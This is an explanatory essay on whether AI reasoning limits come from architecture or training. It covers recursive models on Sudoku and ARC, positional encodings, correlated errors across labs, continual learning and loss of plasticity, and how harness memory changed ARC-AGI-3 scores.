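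Wang and colleagues wanted to show that a better design could succeed with far fewer weights and far less data. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million weights and two parts. The low-level part updates its internal numbers several times, then the high-level part uses the result to update once, which gives the low-level part a new starting point for its next round. The whole process can repeat up to 16 times, each time continuing from where the last one stopped. During training, the network receives a correction after every repetition. HRM writes no intermediate text.

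Both parts of HRM consist of transformer blocks, so it still relies on attention. It is a small transformer that runs its layers repeatedly. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, counts the equivalent of 384 layers in a full run.

Wang and colleagues trained HRM on 1,000 Sudokus, which they expanded into a larger set by swapping digits and shuffling blocks of rows. It solved 55% of the test puzzles, none of which was a rearranged version of a training puzzle. An ordinary eight-layer transformer of the same size solved none. When they gave that transformer 3.8 million training puzzles, it solved 16.9%.

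The experiment supports the claim that eight rounds of attention are too few for gradient descent to learn hard Sudokus from these examples, which is narrower than the claim that the architecture cannot solve them. Wang and colleagues connect the result to the theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers, but those theorems concern inputs that keep growing, and a Sudoku grid always has 81 cells. HRM's repetitions are also capped, so in theory it is a fixed-depth network too, only much deeper. A language model can get more rounds by writing a chain of thought.

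### ARC Prize takes HRM apart

HRM also scored 40.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC tests, while the ordinary transformer scored 21%. Wang and colleagues compared HRM's result with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, but that score came from a hidden set of puzzles. HRM scored 32% on the hidden set, behind o3-mini-high, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 2%.

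ARC Prize then ran an ablation, replacing HRM's two parts with a plain transformer that had the same number of weights and keeping the rest of the pipeline. The transformer version scored within about five points of HRM. Nobody had tuned the training recipe for the plain transformer, and HRM did more computing, so even this small gap may overstate the benefit of the two-part design.

Most of the gain came from the outer loop, in which the network feeds its draft answer back in and improves it. Allowing one round of improvement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. The loop is partly design and partly training, because the network also gets a correction on each pass. ARC Prize separated the two by training one network with up to 16 passes and another with only one, then letting each make a single pass on the test. The first scored more than 15 points higher.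 Both did the same amount of computing on the test, so that gain came from training.

ARC Prize also found that HRM trains on the few solved examples that come with each test puzzle, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other puzzles from the training set, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM recognises a puzzle by an identity code, so it can't attempt one that was missing from its training. A language model attempts each puzzle without first training on its examples, so the ARC scores of the two kinds of system measure different things, even on the same set.

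### What helps on Sudoku

The ablation was on ARC puzzles, where Wang and colleagues found that extra passes at test time helped only a little, though they helped a lot on Sudoku. The best evidence on Sudoku comes from two later systems.

Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network. TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme, and a slightly larger version scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. One important change was to the training. When a network runs in a loop, gradient descent should trace each error back through all the steps, which takes a lot of memory. HRM traces errors through only the last two steps, assuming the network has settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that it had not settled, and traced errors through a full cycle instead.

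Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) went further in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, with a network of 800,000 weights. Their system keeps a list, for each cell, of the digits still possible. A four-layer transformer, run 16 times, scores every digit on these lists, and a program deletes the unlikely ones. If that doesn't finish the puzzle, the program picks an open cell, fixes it to the digit the network rates highest, and continues. When the network detects a contradiction, the program starts again from the original puzzle. The system solved 99.999% of 422,786 test puzzles. In 1.27 million attempts, it gave four wrong answers, and otherwise it was right or gave none.

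The table collects results in which a team changed one thing. The ARC rows are Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading of ARC Prize's ablation.

| Puzzle | The one change | Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | HRM's two parts instead of a plain transformer | Design | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Corrections on every pass instead of one | Mostly training | 19% | 39% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | TRM's errors traced through a full cycle instead of the last step | Training | 56.5% | 87.4% |
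| Sudoku-Extreme | TRM with fixed connections between cells instead of attention | Design | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | Davis and colleagues' layers run 16 times per step instead of once | Design | 48% | 99.9% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | Plain transformer trained on 3.8 million puzzles instead of 1,000 | Training | 0% | 16.9% |

Changes to the architecture and changes to the training each made a large difference on Sudoku. Davis and colleagues report the strongest result for the architectural side. A network that ran its layers only once per step did worse than one that ran them repeatedly, even when it had four times as much training or the full set of training puzzles.

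Davis and colleagues' transformer weighs 729 candidate digits together, nine in each of 81 cells, so the results don't support the claim that a transformer can't weigh several possibilities at once. However, people designed the lists and the search around the network, so a supporter of neurosymbolic AI could fairly count the system as a success for that approach.

Replacing attention also helped only on Sudoku, where fixed connections suit a grid that always has the same 81 cells. Without attention, TRM's score fell from 85.3% to 0% on large mazes and from 44.6% to 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1. The Sudoku gain is an advantage of a specialised design over a general one, rather than a sign of a weakness that only a new architecture can fix.

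The independent analysis *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM, like HRM, depends on identity codes. Its accuracy fell to zero when the code was blank or random. Voting over 1,000 attempts on altered versions of each puzzle added almost 11 points to its first-guess score.

### How current language models do on the same puzzles

Papers kept citing the zero scores from early 2025 long after the models were out of date. In May 2026, *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) copied them from earlier papers and suggested that Sudoku-Extreme tests "a fundamentally different axis" from the one large models are good at. This was still a reasonable guess at the time. Davis and colleagues found that three models from April 2026 solved none of 200 puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models failed a different set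 of Sudokus at every level, except for isolated successes by Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro on the easiest.

By October, Davis and colleagues had results for newer models on a sample of 50 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. GPT-6 Astra solved 68% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44%. With so few puzzles, Astra's true rate could be from about 54% to 79%. A model that ran a solver program would have scored close to 100%, so Astra probably reached its answers through a chain of thought. If Astra is a transformer, as almost all language models are, the claim that transformers cannot do Sudoku is wrong.

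Astra's result does not show what OpenAI changed. The company may have trained the model on more puzzles of this kind, let it write for longer or altered the network. Astra still fails on about a third of puzzles that a specialised network thousands of times smaller solves almost without error. That is a point in favour of specialised designs, but it concerns efficiency.

The recursive models have lost their early lead on ARC as well. Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% on ARC-AGI-1, far above TRM, and in July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

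### Telling the network the order of its input

A smaller design change concerns word order. Attention by itself treats a text as an unordered collection of tokens, so it would not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Developers therefore add a positional encoding, which represents each token's position. Some encodings add a fixed pattern of numbers to each token based on its position, while others make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. Language models can also work without a positional encoding, because each position has access only to the tokens before it, which provides some information about order.

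The choice of design matters most when the test inputs are longer than the training inputs, as in the October 2026 experiment where Altabaa and colleagues went from 32 items in training to 256 in testing. Their 27 configurations combined three network sizes with nine ways of handling position. For a given task and random starting point, every configuration saw the same examples in the same order, so the comparison isolates the effect of the design unusually well.

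No encoding worked on every task:

- Fixed patterns added to each token worked for looking up the symbol at a given position, as long as that position was among the first 20.
- Encodings based on distance worked for finding the last occurrence of a symbol and reading what came next. Five of the 27 configurations succeeded.
- Only a network without any positional encoding learned to match brackets of one type nested to any depth. This happened in one configuration, and in only one of its five training runs.
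- None of the 27 configurations learned parity or binary addition in a way that held up to 256 items.

A plausible explanation for the bracket result is that a network can check brackets of one type by counting how many have opened and closed, which doesn't require position information. That information may only have offered a shortcut that worked up to 32 items and failed on longer sequences.

Most of these networks learned the task at the training lengths. The design influenced which of several possible solutions gradient descent found, and some of those solutions carried over to longer inputs. When a new encoding fixes a failure like this, it shows that the old design led training to a poor solution with these particular examples. With longer or more varied examples, the old design might have led to a better one. If large models behave like these small ones, choosing one encoding for a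 general model will make some kinds of extrapolation easier and others harder.

Addition is the best-known success of this approach. In a 2024 paper by McLeish, Goldstein and colleagues, labeling each digit with its place within its number took Goldstein's network from 20-digit to 100-digit sums. Digits that belong in the same column share a label, so attention can line them up. The labels play much the same role as the extra penalty that taught a small network to multiply. In both cases, people who knew how to do the calculation worked out what the network was missing, and then one team built it into the design while the other added it to the training.

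### What differences between laboratories reveal

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models, but they can compare models from different developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably all use transformers that differ in their details. If one company's models have a weakness that another's lack, the transformer itself is an unlikely cause. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was much better than its rivals at one kind of line-following.

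In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI looked for systematic differences between models. The strongest pattern was that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The next strongest was that some models, most clearly Anthropic's Claude models, were good at agentic tasks, such as working through a long job with software tools, but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. This profile looks like the result of Anthropic's focus on selling tools to programmers, but that isn't certain, because its models may also process images differently. The gap in vision may have narrowed since. On Chartography, a late-2026 test of specialised charts, Claude Opus 5.5 was only about five points behind Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra.

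Karpathy attributes GPT-4 playing chess better than GPT-3.5 to games that OpenAI had added to the pretraining text. Both models were OpenAI transformers. But this evidence is anecdotal, and GPT-4 was a stronger model in general, so it would probably have played somewhat better even without the extra games. To measure their effect, OpenAI would have had to train the same network twice, with and without them.

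### What shared mistakes reveal

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had four options and each model picked a wrong one at random, they would agree a third of the time.

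Kim and colleagues found that models were more likely to share mistakes if they came from the same provider or had the same architecture. But these alone don't explain why models make the same mistakes, because larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both their providers and their architectures differed.

Something else must be pushing the strongest models towards the same wrong answers, and several causes don't involve the architecture. The models learn from much of the same internet text, which repeats the same misconceptions. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong option. Others may have a wrong answer in the official key, so two models that answer correctly would both be marked wrong. As a model improves, these faulty questions make up a growing share of its remaining errors.

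The study also can't rule out the transformer as a cause. Nearly all the models on such leaderboards are transformers, so their "different architectures" are mostly versions of the same basic design. If attention itself caused a mistake, they would probably all make it.

If every laboratory's models share a weakness, the cause can't be peculiar to one company, such as a badly chosen data set. It could still be any of several things the laboratories have in common. Besides using the transformer and internet text, they pretrain models in the same basic way, use similar tokenisation and have the same incentives, since they compete on the same published tests and for the same customers. Some also train on the output of other companies' models, which can pass a weakness on.

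As of spring 2026, every large model tested on Sudoku-Extreme had scored zero. By October, at least one had scored above zero. One success by a transformer, if it holds up on fresh cases, is stronger evidence about the architecture than any number of shared failures, because it shows that the architecture permits a solution.

Shared failures would be more informative if some models differed from the rest in only their architecture or only their training. A laboratory could train a large network of another design on the same text, with the same tokens and rewards, and check whether the weakness persists. It could also train a transformer on very different text to test whether the training is responsible. Both experiments are expensive at the scale of current models, and companies have little commercial reason to publish either.

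## Do models need to go on learning from their own experience?

The large laboratories' models are all transformers trained on internet text, and their weights all stay fixed after release. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction lasts only as long as it stays in the text the model reads.

Whether this is a limit of the design or a missing training signal depends on what exactly people claim:

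- A transformer cannot change after release. This is false, because freezing the weights is the developers' decision, and gradient descent can run on a released network as well as on an unreleased one.
- A network that keeps training on new material forgets what it knew, or gets worse at learning. This is a claim about deep learning's standard methods, whatever the architecture.
- Models need to act and see the results during training. This is a missing-signal claim, and reinforcement learning already provides some of that signal.
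- Models need to go on learning after release, because no training set covers everything they will meet. This is a missing-signal claim too, but developers could use the signal only if they had a training method that can run indefinitely.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued for every claim on this list except the first.

### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating people can make a model competent at most things but probably not superhuman at many important ones. They think developers have used up most of the good human data in mathematics, coding and science, or soon will. That data also doesn't include theorems that no one has discovered yet.

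Silver and Sutton also object to rewards that come from human opinion. If an expert rates a cake recipe after reading it, the reward reflects what the expert expects, so a model that learns from these ratings can't discover a recipe that experts underrate. They call a reward grounded if it reflects what happened, for example when someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports whether it was tasty.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started from about 100,000 proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by trying out steps in a program that checks them. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that practice can take a system beyond the human examples it started with, but weaker evidence for the other agents they have in mind, such as a health adviser that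 follows someone's sleep and diet for months, because health advice can't be checked as quickly or exactly as a proof.

In this essay Silver and Sutton favor the missing-signal explanation. They believe that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. In a footnote they count adapting in context, with no change to the weights, as a way of learning from experience. By that definition, a frozen model that explores an unfamiliar game and changes how it plays is already learning from experience, though only until the game ends.

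### Why Sutton thinks the weights must change

By 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They explained the plan on an investor's podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. When the host pointed out that today's assistants remember things about their users and learn in context, Sutton replied that "their weights never change."

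Their argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents that are just as complex. Everything an agent knows is therefore an approximation. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep adjusting what it knows as it moves around.

For the same reason, Sutton calls the laboratories' reliance on synthetic data "a big mistake". A program that generates training data describes a small, simplified world, and Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is any good. His example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To generate useful data for it, engineers would first have to work out how to navigate that way, whereas the drone could learn by flying.

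The host objected that several self-driving car companies successfully train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulations and correct them whenever they differed from real roads. He wants the agent to build its own simulator and correct it from experience. His point about cost is fair, but it implies that synthetic data works when a company is willing to pay for the engineers. Synthetic data also works where people know the rules exactly, as in arithmetic or Sudoku.

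The big world hypothesis implies that an agent has to adapt, but not that the adaptation has to happen in the weights. Javed accepts that the context can hold part of what an agent learns. He argues for changing the weights as well, on the grounds that some habits are too deep for a note in the context to override. People who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet.

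Storing new knowledge in the weights is not always better than putting it in the prompt, though. In experiments on the reversal curse, models could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact was in their prompt, but not when they had learned it in training.

Javed also explains why developers don't keep training a model while people use it. Updating a whole network on one new example damages what it has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, avoids this by collecting data from many users and then updating its autocomplete model in one large batch. So a product can learn from use, but every user gets the same model, trained on everyone's data.

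Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly change, and keep adding new random units to the network. Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use this method, because it can't be added to an existing one. He and Sutton hope to do so in the next couple of years, so for large language models the cure is still a plan.

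### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei thinks models may not need to go on learning from their own experience. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that training on very broad data and learning within the context both already work. After the broad training, a model knows more than any person about most subjects. He said the two together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, and he expects them to get most of the way there even if they aren't.

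Patel's counterexample was that his video editors learn over months what he and his audience like, and he can't teach a model in the same way. He said that models do about a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, and that no amount of feedback makes them steadily better at it. Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable model could read all the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the comments online, and could ask the staff questions.

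Amodei compares a context of a million tokens to days or weeks of human reading. At 250 words a minute, a million words take about 67 hours to read, a little over eight working days. Six months of reading at the same pace would cover about 15 million words. Patel noted that context lengths had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, but much more slowly since. He also noted that users find models less reliable when the context is very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Long contexts take a lot of memory to serve, and a model may do badly on them if it was trained on shorter ones.

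Amodei's best evidence comes from programming. He said that unfamiliarity with a company's code is not one of the main complaints he sees about Claude Code, because the model reads the code when it starts work. Patel pointed out that programming is unusual because the code itself records most of what a newcomer has to learn. Few jobs leave such a record. A good editor's sense of when to cut, for example, is probably not written down anywhere. So the success of coding agents is weak evidence about whether context is enough for other jobs. Anthropic is also working on continual learning as a hedge, and Amodei gave it a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

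### Networks that stop learning

Even if a laboratory kept training its model for years and found a way to prevent forgetting, the model could still lose the ability to learn anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a 2024 Nature paper by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, showed that this gradually happens to standard networks.

Their simplest experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Pairing its 1,000 categories gives about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. A network trained on 1,200 pictures for one task, was tested on 200 others, and moved on to the next pair. The tasks didn't get harder, so a falling score would mean the network was learning less well. On early tasks it got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, a much simpler model that can't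 learn complicated patterns. Changing the training settings changed when the decline began but didn't prevent it.

In a second experiment, an image network learned to recognise five categories, then ten, and so on up to 100, keeping all the old pictures in its training set. Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network trained from scratch at each stage. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 categories it became a handicap, and at the end the first network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

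The third experiment used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to walk. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, a standard algorithm did worse after each change. Even when the friction stayed the same, the ant improved for about three million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. In reinforcement learning, the data change even in a fixed environment because the learner's behaviour changes.

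Inside the networks, many units (the artificial neurons) had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active, and others had become near copies of one another. A network starts with random weights, which give it a varied stock of units to build on, and ordinary training gradually uses up that variety. The remedy, continual backpropagation, puts some of it back. After each ordinary training step, the program does the following:

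1. It updates a score for every unit, based on how strong the unit's output is and how heavily later units rely on it.
2. It picks out the unit with the lowest score among those that have been in place long enough to prove useful.
3. It gives this unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit can't disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a fixed number of steps, since a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise have the lowest score.

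Replacement is rare, happening about once every 200 steps in a 512-unit layer of the picture network. Yet with this change, the network that learned 100 categories no longer fell behind a fresh one, and the network trained on paired pictures kept its ability to learn over thousands of tasks. With a small added penalty on large weights, the ant also kept walking on both kinds of floor.

Dohare and colleagues write in their abstract that gradient descent is not enough, and in their discussion that the problem is "not intrinsic to deep learning". Both claims are right, because a network gradually loses its ability to learn under the standard training method but keeps it with a small addition to that method. This supports the view that developers can't just keep training models with today's methods. It gives much less support to replacing deep learning altogether, as Chollet wants to do.

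### Does this happen to language models?

The networks in the Nature paper were small and worked on pictures or simulated robots. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same decline in transformers trained on ordinary text. They trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million weights, on five billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, then went through the languages again with new text. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on five billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. They discarded the copy, so the model itself never learned any Vietnamese.

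At first, knowing more of the other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn. Later the trend reversed in every model, sooner in the smaller ones. The two smallest got worse from the first round on, and the model with 83 million weights got worse only after the seventh. Three of the models also declined when they trained on a mix of all eight languages, so abrupt switches between languages were not the only cause. The effect was small, though, and differences between the languages often hid it.

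Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the point where the decline starts:

T = 1.3 × 10^(−5) × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of five-billion-token blocks of training. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size lets it train only about 1.8 times as long before the decline. For a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, in which models of that size became harder to train further after more than two trillion tokens. For seven billion weights, the formula gives about nine trillion tokens, which fits their finding of no consistent decline in models of that size after two trillion.

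If the formula held for a model with a trillion weights, more than 3,000 times the size of the largest model in the experiment, the decline would start after about 540 trillion tokens. The multilingual collection that the researchers drew on has 6.3 trillion. The largest models may therefore not reach that point during pretraining, although it isn't safe to extrapolate so far, and the researchers call the fit "decent but not perfect". A model that kept learning for years would have more time to reach it.

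They conclude that scale alone will not prevent the problem, which the formula supports. They also call the problem a fundamental property of neural network training, which goes too far because they tested only the standard training method. They suggest continual backpropagation and stronger limits on the size of weights as possible remedies but tried neither. *FIRE* (2026) tested a remedy on language models. Models that had trained for longer learned new text less well, and resetting all the weights was worse than leaving them alone. A partial reset, designed to keep what the network knew, preserved its ability to learn even after the longest pretraining. As with the picture networks, changing only the training method helped.

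### Learning a game's rules by playing it

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn from experience without any change to its weights, because players have to work out the rules of its games by acting. The best model at its launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of ARC Prize's paper on the test. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own way of managing context. No later verified result on the Standard harness seems to be public.

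The Standard harness keeps only Astra's own notes, while the Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize reports that the Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the Standard run. On the games and settings that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast, according to The Next Web. Presumably Astra spent less effort working things out again.

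Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% on the Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from a fuller record of earlier moves and their results.

Astra's weights were the same in all these runs, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what the software left in the context, not from anything the network couldn't represent or hadn't learned about exploring games. Someone who saw only the lower score might have wrongly blamed the transformer or its training. A critic could still say that taking good notes is part of the skill, and that a model that loses so much when it depends on its own notes is weak at it. More training in taking notes might fix that.

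GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored eight times as high on the same harness, so the harness can't explain that rise. OpenAI has not said what produced it. Many news reports compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the effects of a better model and a better memory.

Other companies' models may gain as much from a better memory. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), which offers machine-written summaries of a TechCrunch article, says that Nvidia researchers raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by using their own harness to manage the model's memory. The summaries don't mention whether the researchers tested it on the hidden games that ARC Prize uses to verify scores. If they used games they could see, they could have adapted the harness to those games.

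These results weigh against the claim that a model with fixed weights can't learn something new by acting. They are much weaker evidence about Patel's video editors, because a game is over quickly and everything that matters in it fits into the context. The model starts the next game with the same weights, so it doesn't get better at such games by playing them, whereas people presumably do.

### How much practice people and models need

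Sutton and Javed's criticism is partly that models need far too much practice. ARC-AGI-3 is one of the few tests that has measured how much practice models and people need on the same task, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly all its levels. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called this effectively human parity and singled out how efficiently the model learns to handle new environments.

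The count of actions covers only what a player does inside the game, and leaves out the computing the model does between moves and everything it learned beforehand. Amodei grants that models train on trillions of tokens and that no person sees trillions of words. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. Two trillion tokens, the amount after which more training began to harm the billion-weight models in Springer and colleagues' study, is about 1.5 trillion words, or nearly 7,000 times as many. People also learn from what they see and do, so a count of words understates their experience, but it is hard to see how that could explain the whole gap in a subject like programming.

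Both comparisons are fair, but they measure different things. Astra can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game with about as little practice as a person, which is the kind of learning Amodei relies on. Building a network that can do this still takes far more data than a human childhood provides. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on many similar games, in which case the comparison with people leaves out some of Astra's practice.
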